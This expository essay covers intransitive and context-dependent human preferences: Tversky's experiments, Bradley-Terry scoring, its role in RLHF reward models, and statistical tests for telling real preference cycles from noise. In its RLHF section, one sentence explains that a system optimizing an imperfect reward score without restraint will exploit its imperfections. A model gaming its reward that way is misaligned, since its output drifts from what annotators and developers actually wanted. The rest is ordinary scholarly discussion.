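# Inconsistent, Intransitive and Context-Dependent Human Preferences

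## What are consistent preferences, and why do learners assume them?

Economists and psychologists call a person's preferences consistent when the person's choices fit a single ranking of the options, and that ranking stays the same however someone words the question or asks for the answer. Much of economic theory assumes such preferences, and so do the usual methods for training AI systems on human judgments. People's actual choices often don't fit this assumption. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a man who sets out to buy the simplest model of a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a good radio for another $47 and power brakes for another $64. Each increase seems negligible to the man, and several steps later he has a car with every accessory for $2,593. He may then decide that the extras aren't worth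 $504 and that he would rather have the simplest model. If so, no single ranking fits his preferences, because he preferred each car to the one before it but prefers the first car to the last.

### Rankings and scores

A preference relation records, for each pair of options a person compares, whether she prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. The relation is complete if it has an entry for every pair. This is a demanding condition, because a person who cannot decide between two careers is not necessarily indifferent between them. The relation is transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. The car buyer's choices violate transitivity, and the closed chain they form is called a preference cycle.

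Suppose every option has a numerical utility score u, and a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). If she prefers x to y and y to z, then u(x) > u(y) > u(z), so she also prefers x to z. A cycle would require u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which would make u(x) greater than itself. Tversky pointed out that the source of the scores makes no difference. They may add up a dozen features of a car or reflect a whim, but her preferences are transitive as long as each option gets one value and she picks the option with the higher value. Conversely, any complete and transitive preference relation over a finite list of options can be represented by such a score, because one can number the options from the bottom of the ranking upwards. Anyone who fits a single score to a person's choices therefore assumes in advance that her preferences contain no cycles.

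Scores need two further assumptions, which Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls description invariance and procedure invariance. Description invariance means that wording does not matter as long as the options stay the same. Minced beef that is 90 percent lean is the same as minced beef with 10 percent fat, so a shopper's ranking should not depend on the label. Procedure invariance means that the method of asking does not matter either. Slovic compares this to weighing two objects, which come out in the same order whether one sets them on opposite pans of a balance or weighs each separately on a sliding scale. Choosing between two options resembles using the balance, and naming a price or a rating for each resembles using the scale. If the two methods give different rankings for the same person, there is no single u to find, because choosing and pricing follow different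 ones.

### Choices that vary

Tversky noted that someone who faces the same pair of options repeatedly will often choose x on some occasions and y on others, even when nothing suggests that her tastes have changed. A fixed ranking doesn't allow for this variation, so he worked with the choice probability p(x,y), the share of occasions on which she chooses x when only x and y are on offer. He counted x as preferred when that share is above one half. Consistency then becomes a matter of degree. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) sets out a series of principles, from identical choices on every occasion to less demanding ones, including a form of stochastic transitivity, which restates transitivity for choice probabilities.

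The Bradley-Terry model ties these probabilities to scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each option has a positive strength s, and

p(x,y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)).

If u is the logarithm of s, the same formula reads

p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))),

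so the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Take strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for x, y and z. A person then chooses x over y with probability 4/6, or about 67 percent, and y over z with probability 2/3, again 67 percent. For x against z the model leaves no freedom: the probability has to be 4/5. The odds multiply along the chain (2 to 1, times 2 to 1, makes 4 to 1), and this property is enough by itself to derive the whole model. In its extension to menus of three or more options the model also implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), Luce's condition that a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged.

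The model does allow occasional cycles. If the person in the example makes each of the three comparisons once, independently, her answers form a cycle about 18 percent of the time. The two possible directions are equally likely, at 4/45 each, so these cycles are noise around a ranking. But the model can't represent a lasting cycle. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each two thirds of the time, in equal numbers of trials. The Bradley-Terry fit depends only on how many comparisons each option wins, and here every option wins equally often. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, as if this person had no preferences, when in fact she has three fairly strong ones.

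### Where AI training relies on this

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of the model in AI. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. They then show annotators a prompt with two or more of the model's answers and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the Bradley-Terry formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, because a system that optimizes an imperfect score without restraint will exploit the imperfections.

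Most of the assumptions come from the reward model. It gives each answer one number, so all possible answers to a prompt have a complete and transitive ranking. Only score differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) adds that the usual methods fit one reward function for everybody. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model but keep an implicit score difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry as the most common basis for training reward models.

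The invariance assumptions enter earlier, when people give their answers. Lambert (2026), in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, shows how much answer formats differ. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle, so they had to favor one response, while some public comparison sites let users declare a tie. Developers then reduce nearly all of these judgments to one chosen and one rejected response, which treats the formats as interchangeable ways of measuring a preference. Training on the same labels long afterwards also assumes that people's preferences haven't changed.

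Lambert concludes that RLHF relies on the axioms of utility theory and that "essentially none" of them hold. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumptions are a reasonable approximation when annotators agree on what they are judging, already have settled views and use a form that does not distort those views. This more qualified claim seems easier to defend. The conditions probably hold for many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better. They are less likely to hold for judgments about political neutrality or harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues report systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings.

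Learners make these assumptions for practical reasons, though many people in the field regard them as false. People can often say which of two answers is better when they could not write a good one themselves, so comparisons are easier to collect than good answers. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, and a learner without a model of how the pairs relate would need data on every one. A learner that assumes each option has a score only has to estimate a hundred numbers. If the score depends on features of the text, it also extends to answers that nobody has compared, and estimating it becomes a version of logistic regression, a standard statistical tool. The last step of the pipeline also needs a quantity to maximize, which cyclic preferences do not supply.

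### Preferences reported and preferences constructed

Whether the approximation is good depends partly on what a preference is. Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires that Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used in 1990. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. He represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls pitches as they are, and represents the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and represents the view that people form preferences when they are asked for them. Slovic thought the evidence favored the third view.

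On this thesis, a person puts her answer together while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at that moment, rather than looking it up on a "master list". *Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) reviewed the field from the same standpoint, and *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) gave a reason for it: people have limited capacity to process information, so they often have no well-defined preference in advance and fall back on strategies that depend on the task. Slovic lists several of these strategies, such as starting from one number and adjusting it, going by the most important attribute, or discarding differences that look inessential. The car buyer does the last of these. He ignores the cost of each accessory because it is small, but when he compares the two ends of the chain, the costs he ignored add up to $504.

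The opposing view holds that people have stable preferences and that their choices vary because they make errors in reporting them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, consider this reasonable for people who choose highly consistently. It works less well for the many people who split their choices almost evenly between two options, because their error rate would have to be close to one half, and the supposed true preference would then explain almost nothing. Defenders of stable preferences still have a fair complaint about the evidence. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on work by the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson, most experiments in this tradition do not check whether an effect lasts, and steadier preferences may emerge once people have lived with what they chose. The discovered preference hypothesis goes further and holds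 that practice and feedback reveal preferences people already had.

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, take a position in between, treating preferences as products of memory that are neither fixed nor built from nothing each time. In one of their examples, a supermarket played French music on some days and German music on others. Each country's wine sold better on the days its music played, and most of the shoppers denied that the music had affected them. On this account, a shopper's memories of wines last, but the music changes which ones come to mind first. This also fits the limits Slovic set on his own thesis, which concerned choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgical treatments. His thesis allows for a person to have a stable preference for tea over coffee.

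If people report a fixed preference with random error, a learner can recover it by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. If they construct the preference when asked, averaging gives a mixture of answers that depend on the wording, the interface and the person's mood each time. That mixture may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They object when the variation follows surface wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn, or when the annotator had no preference at all.

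### Variation, contradiction and disagreement

Different situations can produce the same contradictory-looking data. Regenwetter and colleagues tell of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places to meet. Each pair comes up 30 times, and she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times each. He begins to doubt her rationality, but she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Her ranking is transitive every day, but it differs from day to day.

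A structurally contradictory person has no ranking even on a single day. Tversky describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. He goes by the scores only when they differ by more than three points, and otherwise takes the more experienced applicant. Suppose Ann has a score of 110 and six years of experience, Ben 112 and four years, and Cal 114 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal because of experience, but Cal to Ann because of intelligence. He applies his rule carefully and will give the same three answers tomorrow. If he compares the applicants two at a time and keeps the winner, Cal gets the job when he starts with Ann and Ben, and Ann gets it when he starts with Ben and Cal.

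Disagreement within a group can produce the same pattern even when each person's preferences are consistent. If three annotators each hold one of the adviser's three daily rankings and vote on every pair, each vote splits two to one and the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward model that pools the votes has to compromise between the three people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the usual Bradley-Terry training can then act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody deliberately chose for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

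All of these can produce the same numbers. Two thirds of the time, the adviser chooses each place over the next one. The same rate holds for the three annotators taken together, and would hold for an employer with a fixed cycle who slips in a third of his decisions. A record of how one person compares all the options on one occasion would help tell these cases apart. On any given Monday, the adviser's three answers form a ranking, and so do each annotator's, while the employer's often do not. Preference datasets seldom include such a record, because the usual entry is a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify how preferences are distributed among them, and a learner needs rankings of at least three answers.

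## How can a real preference cycle be told from noise?

Transitivity is a deterministic rule, so a single exception violates it. But people's choices vary, and even someone with a fixed ranking will sometimes make choices that form a cycle by accident. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce considered this mismatch one of the unsolved problems of his field. Luce's challenge, as Regenwetter and colleagues describe it, is to restate the rule as a claim about choice probabilities and then find a statistical test that suits the claim. Much of the dispute about preference cycles is over how to restate the rule, because the same choices can satisfy one version and violate another.

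### Counting cycles

Some researchers ask for each comparison once, count the triples of options in which a person's choices form a cycle, and treat the total as that person's degree of intransitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues show that this can be badly misleading, because two people who are each one reversed pair away from a perfect ranking can have very different totals. Suppose a woman and a man each compare the whole numbers from 0 to 101 and prefer the larger number in every pair but one. The woman prefers 0 to 2, which gives her one cycle: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. The man prefers 0 to 101, which gives him 100 cycles, because every number from 1 to 100 forms a cycle with 0 and 101.

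Comparing the number of cycles in a person's choices with the number expected by chance doesn't help much. Someone who answers at random has no more cycles than chance predicts, and so would pass as transitive. Three options compared in pairs allow eight patterns of answers, two of them cyclic, so random answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With a dozen or more options, almost every possible pattern contains a cycle.

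A third approach compares how often a cycle and its reverse occur, assuming that noise produces both equally often. That assumption holds for Bradley-Terry noise but not for other kinds, as Birnbaum (2021) illustrates in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*. Suppose 100 people all rank x over y over z, and each has a 20 percent chance of answering any comparison wrongly. About 13 people will give the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x, which takes one mistake, and about 3 will give the reverse cycle, which takes two. The difference looks systematic, although nobody in the group has a cyclic preference.

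### Stochastic transitivity

The most common restatement uses choice probabilities. Suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half. Three conditions of increasing strength are then:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(x,z) ≥ 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: p(x,z) ≥ min{p(x,y), p(y,z)}.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(x,z) ≥ max{p(x,y), p(y,z)}.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong condition, because the score difference between x and z is the sum of the two smaller differences. The weak condition holds under much weaker assumptions. If a person has one score per option, and noise is equally likely to favor either option, she will choose the higher-scoring option at least half the time. Most researchers who look for cycles, including Tversky in 1969, have therefore tested the weak condition.

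The argument for weak stochastic transitivity assumes that a person's scores for the options don't change. The adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place chose the alumni center (x) over the library (y) and the library over the coffee shop (z) two thirds of the time each, but the alumni center over the coffee shop only one third of the time. Her choices violate the condition, although she had a transitive ranking every day. The condition in effect treats one person's choices on different occasions as votes and takes the majority, so a Condorcet cycle can appear within a single person. A violation therefore rules out a fixed ranking with symmetric noise, but not a changing ranking or noise biased in one direction.

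The weak condition also ignores the size of a majority, so 51 percent counts the same as 99 percent. When people hardly care which option they get, chance alone can easily produce a violation. If someone is indifferent among three options and picks at random, their majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, for any odd number of repetitions of each pair.

### The triangle inequality

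Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a test that allows a person's ranking to change between occasions. In their mixture model, the person draws one transitive ranking on each occasion and chooses by it, so p(x,y), the probability of choosing x over y, is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y. The model does not restrict which transitive rankings the person draws or how often.

This is enough to derive a testable limit. Whenever a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. So p(x,z) is at least the probability that both of the other two relations hold at once. The first fails with probability 1 − p(x,y) and the second with probability 1 − p(y,z), so the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these. Therefore

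p(x,z) ≥ 1 − [1 − p(x,y)] − [1 − p(y,z)],

which rearranges to the triangle inequality:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. Bob's adviser seems more rational. He chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. All three rates are above one half, so he passes the weak test, but not the moderate or strong one. However, 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit. If he were going to the nearest place, he would choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, whatever his teaching timetable. The two tests therefore disagree about both advisers.

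The mixture model lets people change their ranking at will, but it still rules out many patterns of choice. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) shows that with three options, the triangle inequalities implied by the model allow two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. With five options, the shares fall to about 5 percent and 12 percent. Up to five options, any set of probabilities that satisfies the triangle inequalities could come from some mixture of rankings. For larger sets, the model implies further inequalities, and their number soon becomes unmanageable.

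Real data can fail the test by chance. Jim's adviser sits exactly on the limit, so her observed choices would often cross it by luck, and the usual significance tests are inaccurate at such a boundary. Counting broken inequalities is no better than counting cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues compare it to flipping ten coins 20 times each. If every coin comes up heads nine or eleven times, all ten have missed the expected count, but there is no reason to think any of them is biased. A single coin that lands heads 20 times in a row, however, is strong evidence of bias.

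A significant violation rules out any mixture of rankings without ties, provided people always choose according to the ranking they hold at that moment. It doesn't show that transitivity is the assumption that failed, because experimenters usually force a choice, so participants cannot report indifference or a lack of preference. Passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive either, since a mixture that includes cycles could produce the same choice probabilities.

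### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum objects that the mixture model does not allow for mistakes. Someone who always ranks x over y over z could answer wrongly 10 percent of the time on x against y and on y against z, and 30 percent of the time on x against z. Their choice rates would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as those of Bob's adviser, so he too may have had a constant ranking. Some pairs are harder to compare than others, though it would be a little strange for him to make the most mistakes about the two places furthest apart in his ranking. Birnbaum argues that researchers should measure error rates rather than make assumptions about them.

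The tests can also miss real cycles. Suppose a person holds the cycle x over y over z over x a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and the ranking x over y over z the rest. She then chooses x over y two thirds of the time, and likewise y over z and x over z. These rates satisfy both the weak condition and the triangle inequality, even though her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time. Choice proportions are averaged separately for each pair, so they don't show which choices she made together.

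Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses that lost information. The experimenter asks each question twice within a short session, with other questions in between, and assumes that true preferences don't change during the session. Any reversal must then be an error. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers x to y in a given session, and e the probability that she answers this question wrongly. Then

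P(x both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e).

The second formula does not contain p, so the rate of reversals gives the error rate e directly. If she reverses herself in 18 percent of sessions, e is 10 percent, and the first formula then gives p. If p is one half, she chooses x half the time overall, but she chooses it twice in the same session 41 percent of the time. Someone who drew a new preference for every answer would choose x twice only 25 percent of the time.

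Three comparisons allow eight possible patterns of true preference, six transitive and two cyclic. Birnbaum's model assigns a probability to each pattern and an error rate to each comparison. He fits the model to all 64 combinations of first and second answers, then fits it again with the probability of both cycles set to zero. If the second fit is significantly worse, a mixture of rankings with independent errors cannot account for the answers.

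One student in his experiment compared three gambles in each of 30 sessions. X paid $12 with probability two thirds and otherwise $2, Y paid $8 for certain, and Z paid $20 with probability one third and otherwise $4. Early on, the student mostly preferred Y to X and X to Z. In each of the last eight sessions, the student chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and the same cycle appeared in three similar sets of gambles. Pooled over all sessions, the student chose X over Y 45 percent of the time, Y over Z always, and Z over X 33 percent of the time. Those pooled figures pass both the weak test and the triangle inequality, despite the consistent cycle in the last eight sessions.

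Birnbaum also disputes the statistics behind the triangle test, which treat each choice as an independent draw. Regenwetter and colleagues had put unrelated gambles between repetitions to make independence plausible. In Birnbaum's data, people repeated their choices more often within a session than between sessions, and most repeated them less often as the sessions grew further apart. This weakens the significance test more than it weakens the inequality, which can be derived without assuming that successive draws are independent.

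The true-and-error model counts a mistake as a true preference if someone misreads a question the same way twice. Three of Birnbaum's 22 participants departed significantly from the model, including the student with the cycle, though it is hard to see how that could explain eight sessions of identical answers. Birnbaum and Quan simulated several violations of the model's assumptions in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020*. The method still distinguished transitive from cyclic processes when error rates depended on true preferences, but it underestimated how common a preference pattern was if people made more errors while holding it.

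### Using response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish real cycles from noise. Psychologists have documented for over a century that people choose faster and make fewer errors when a choice is easy, so a slow choice is more likely to be a mistake. If noise causes most apparent cycles, at least one choice in a typical cycle should be slow.

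To make this exact, they give each pair a strength of preference v(x,y), which is positive when the person prefers x. It need not be a difference between two scores, so v can be positive all the way around a cycle. On each occasion noise that averages zero shifts the strength up or down. She chooses x if the result is positive and y if it is negative, and she chooses faster the further the result is from zero. Let F(x,y)(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within time t. Their theorem concerns this condition:

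p(x,y)F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x)F(y,x)(t).

If she has chosen x at least as often as y among the decisions made by every deadline t, she prefers x to y or is indifferent. If she has also chosen x more often than y by some deadline, she strictly prefers x.

A choice is made before a given deadline when the noisy pull toward the chosen option exceeds a certain strength. If the condition holds at every deadline, then pulls above any given strength are at least as common toward x as toward y. The average pull therefore cannot favor y, and because the noise averages zero, the average pull is v(x,y). The noise does not have to be symmetric for this to hold.

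Alós-Ferrer and colleagues apply this to two people from an earlier experiment with five gambles, which ranged from a 29 percent chance of $500 (gamble 1) to a 41 percent chance of $400 (gamble 5). Subject 26 chose gamble 1 over 2 in 55 percent of trials, 2 over 3 in 80 percent, and 3 over 1 in 60 percent. Subject 27 chose 5 over 4 in 65 percent, 4 over 3 in 90 percent, and 3 over 5 in 60 percent. Both subjects' choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. For subject 27 the condition holds for all three pairs, so the method identifies a cyclic preference. For subject 26 it holds for the first two pairs but fails for gambles 3 and 1, because at some deadlines the subject had chosen gamble 1 more often, despite choosing gamble 3 more often overall. Subject 26 may or may not have a cyclic preference, since the condition is sufficient for a preference but not necessary.

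The method also handles Jim's adviser correctly, as long as her speed reflects how much she cares. If her favorite place each day scores 2, the next 1 and the last 0, she prefers the alumni center to the library by one point on two days, and the library to the alumni center by two points on the third. She chooses the library less often but faster, so the condition fails at short deadlines and the method finds no cycle. If she instead looked at a map and answered equally fast every day, the condition would hold for all three pairs, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that her preferences were cyclic.

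Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' claim that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain a cycle they identify holds only for models that meet their assumptions. Those assumptions exclude people whose speed is unrelated to the strength of their preference, people whose quick answers are the careless ones, and noise with a consistent bias toward one option, which the method would count as preference. At very long deadlines the condition reduces to choosing x at least half the time, so apart from exact ties the method can only find cycles that already violate the weak condition. It would have missed the cycle in the pooled choices of Birnbaum's student. The theorem also takes the choice frequencies and response times as known, but each pair in the experiment came up only about 20 times. Subject 27's 60 percent is roughly 12 choices against 8, and a fair coin tossed 20 times lands heads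 at least 12 times in about a quarter of trials.

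## Do individual people have intransitive preferences?

Some people have intransitive preferences, at least in experiments designed to produce cycles. Most of the evidence comes from choices between simple gambles, and much of the argument is about Tversky's 1969 experiment. He wanted to know whether anyone could produce reliable cycles, and he did not claim to measure how common they are.

### Tversky's experiments

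Tversky used five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 (gamble e). At each step the prize fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose by 1/24, which raised the expected value from $1.46 to $1.83. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily overlook a difference of 1/24. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, but to choose e over a because they would notice the large difference in the chance of winning.

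Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and saw every pair 20 times, with other gambles in between. Each week they played one of their choices for real money. Six of the eight made majority choices that formed cycles, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his test five of the six violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly. The first student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose a over e only 15 percent of the time.

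Another student explained afterwards that he chose the gamble with the higher prize when two gambles were close and the one with the better odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had been transitive.

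In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants who had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of the students, estimated the threshold above which each one acted on a difference in ability, and made up new applicants to fit those thresholds. About 31 percent of the triples in their choices were cyclic, compared with the 20 percent he would have expected from the best-fitting transitive probabilities. One student said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when Tversky described the threshold rule to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

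### The reanalyses

In 1985 the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong distribution for his significance test. With the right one, they found only one significant violation among the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction. But the correction was too cautious. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, repeated the test with more accurate methods and found three significant violations. Tversky's screening used separate data, so it doesn't bias the test for any one student, but it does affect how likely three violations are to arise by chance. If the ten students he sent home would have shown no significant violation, three or more significant results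 among 18 people would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues retested the data with the triangle inequality, which allows for changing rankings. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it, but only one did so clearly, and another was right at the 5 percent threshold. The team also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who compared Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set with equal expected values, and a third set with prizes such as movie rentals and sandwiches. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two violated the inequality significantly, which is about what chance would produce. Both came from the same person, though, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

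These results show that a mixture of transitive rankings can account for most of the data, but they are weaker evidence that the students had such rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues' test detected 77 percent of simulated violations, but those came from the whole range of possible choice probabilities, and Tversky had predicted much milder ones. The first student in Tversky's study violated six triangle inequalities, none by more than 0.15, and the result was not significant on this test (p = 0.34).

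### Predicting who will cycle

Ranyard and colleagues compared specific theories of how people choose. In their main model, the strength of a person's preference for the gamble with the higher prize changes steadily with the number of steps d between the two gambles. For Tversky's first student the best-fitting formula is

v = 2.52 − 0.98d.

The student prefers the higher prize when v is positive and the better odds when it is negative, so the preference switches between two and three steps. This gives a cycle: a over b (one step), b over d (two steps), but d over a (three steps). If v is converted to a probability the way the Bradley-Terry model converts a score difference, the student should choose the higher prize 82, 64, 40 and 20 percent of the time at one, two, three and four steps. The actual averages were 81, 65, 43 and 15 percent. Someone who followed this formula exactly would have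 cyclic preferences but would violate the triangle inequality by less than 0.08, which is too small to detect reliably with 20 repetitions of each pair.

Ranyard and colleagues applied the model, and another in which the preference switches abruptly at a threshold, to Tversky's gamble experiment and four repetitions of it. The five experiments had 116 participants, but the experimenters screened out 26 of them and didn't publish their choices. A model with cyclic preferences had the most support for 41 people, which is 46 percent of the 90 with data, or 35 percent of all participants if none of the 26 had cyclic preferences. Four of the 41 were among Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students.

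The comparison gives the cyclic models some advantage. For Tversky's first student, the data support the formula over a mixture of rankings by a factor of more than 10,000, but this is partly because the formula is more specific. It has two adjustable numbers, while the mixture model allows any combination of 120 rankings and so makes only vague predictions. A transitive model restricted to particular rankings might do much better.

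The predictions are more persuasive. In four of the experiments, researchers could use one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would be cyclic. The second set strongly supported a cyclic model for 20 of the 29 people with a predicted cycle, but for only 5 of the 31 others with data. Random errors would not carry over from one set of choices to another like this. But the predictions failed in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, where they were right for only two of six people.

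### Small trades that lead back to the start

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their response-time test to two existing experiments. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people each made 960 choices. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose between gambles in a brain scanner. Ranyard and colleagues also included the second experiment among the five they analyzed, so their results are not independent of those reported here. On average, a participant's majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in 20.56 percent of 95 possible cycles in the first experiment and 15.42 percent of 306 in the second. These are percentages of cycles, not of people, and many of the cycles overlap because any cycle of four options contains a cycle of three.

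On average, 19.24 percent of a person's violations passed the strict test in the first experiment and 39.58 percent in the second. Those that passed make up roughly 4 percent of all possible cycles in the first experiment and 6 to 8 percent in the second. The test leaves the other violations undecided, and some that passed probably did so by chance, because people saw each pair only a few times. Everyone in the first experiment had a rate of confirmed cycles above zero, which would mean that practically everyone had at least one cyclic preference, a far higher share than any other analysis found.

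In the most common of the cycles that survive, a person makes several small trades and then reverses them all in one large trade. Suppose someone in the scanner experiment has a 38 percent chance of $425. She trades it for a 35 percent chance of $450, then for a 32 percent chance of $475, then for a 29 percent chance of $500. Each time she gives up three percentage points for another $25. Then she compares her last gamble with her first, decides that nine percentage points are worth more than $75, and trades back. The exchange rate is the same throughout, but she gives up probability for money in the small trades and money for probability in the large one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' test could identify all four of these preferences for 18 of the 30 participants, and 12 of those 18 had this cycle.

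In the other experiment, the most common cycles ran the opposite way. People gave up $1.27 for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, did so again, and then gave up 2/24 to get $2.54 back. Difficulty seeing small differences in probability can't explain these cycles. In both kinds of cycle, people make a series of small trades and then reverse them with one large trade.

### How comparing attributes produces cycles

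Cycles become possible when people don't give each option a single value, but compare options one attribute at a time and then combine the results. Take three job candidates with scores on three tests:

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 50 |

A, B and C each have a total score of 150, so someone who adds up the scores is indifferent between them. An employer who picks whoever does better on more tests prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two tests to one.

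An employer can also use all the scores and still end up with a cycle. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person takes the difference on each attribute, decides how much it matters, and adds up the results. If A leads B by 20 on two attributes and B leads A by 40 on another, they are tied when a difference of 40 matters exactly twice as much as a difference of 20. When it matters less than twice as much, A wins, and the same holds for every pair in the cycle. For example, if the importance of a difference is its square root, A's advantages add up to 8.9 and B's to 6.3. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this model guarantees transitivity only if the importance of every difference is proportional to its size. With two attributes, importance can follow a curve, but it has to be the same curve for both, apart from a change of units. His lexicographic semiorder, the rule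 of the employer who ignored small differences in intelligence, is an extreme case in which differences below a threshold count for nothing.

Regret theory predicts a cycle in the other direction. If the three tests are treated as three equally likely outcomes of a draw, and the scores as the dollars each bet pays, then someone who chooses A over B gets $40 less in one outcome and $20 more in each of the other two. The theory assumes that one large regret is worse than two regrets half the size, so it predicts that people will choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Some experiments have found cycles in this direction, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note later results by the economists Starmer and Sugden that may contradict the regret explanation.

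*Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) proposes a mechanism called selective integration, in which people add up the values as they see them but give less weight to whichever value is lower at that moment. If they reduce the lower score by a fifth, A beats B by 144 (70 + 50 + 24) to 134 (40 + 24 + 70), because B has the lower score twice. B also beats C, and C beats A, by the same 10 points.

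To test this, Tsetsos and colleagues showed 28 people nine pairs of bars in quick succession and paid them for choosing the side with the greater average height. In some trials the averages were equal, but one side had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that side 61 to 63 percent of the time in all three comparisons of a cycle. The effect remained when the bars appeared more slowly and grew when there were more of them, so the speed does not seem to be the cause. People also responded to how much taller the bars were, so they were not simply counting how often each side had the taller bar. When the averages differed, people were more accurate if the better side was also the more variable one, as selective integration predicts.

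In their last experiment, the bars stood for the qualities of job candidates, and 11 of 21 people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Only three failed the triangle test. Tsetsos and colleagues consider that test too conservative for their data, but the result suggests that participants may have looked at one randomly chosen quality each time. Like Jim's adviser, they would then have had a transitive ranking on every occasion and still violated weak stochastic transitivity. However, they answered 85 to 98 percent of the ordinary trials correctly, which they probably couldn't have done by looking at a single bar.

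Butler and Pogrebna (2018) looked for cycles among gambles, using the rule of choosing whichever gamble is more likely to pay more than the other, which is similar to counting wins. The student of Birnbaum's who repeated one cycle for eight sessions chose between three gambles of this kind. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time, so the rule produces the same cycle as the student's choices.

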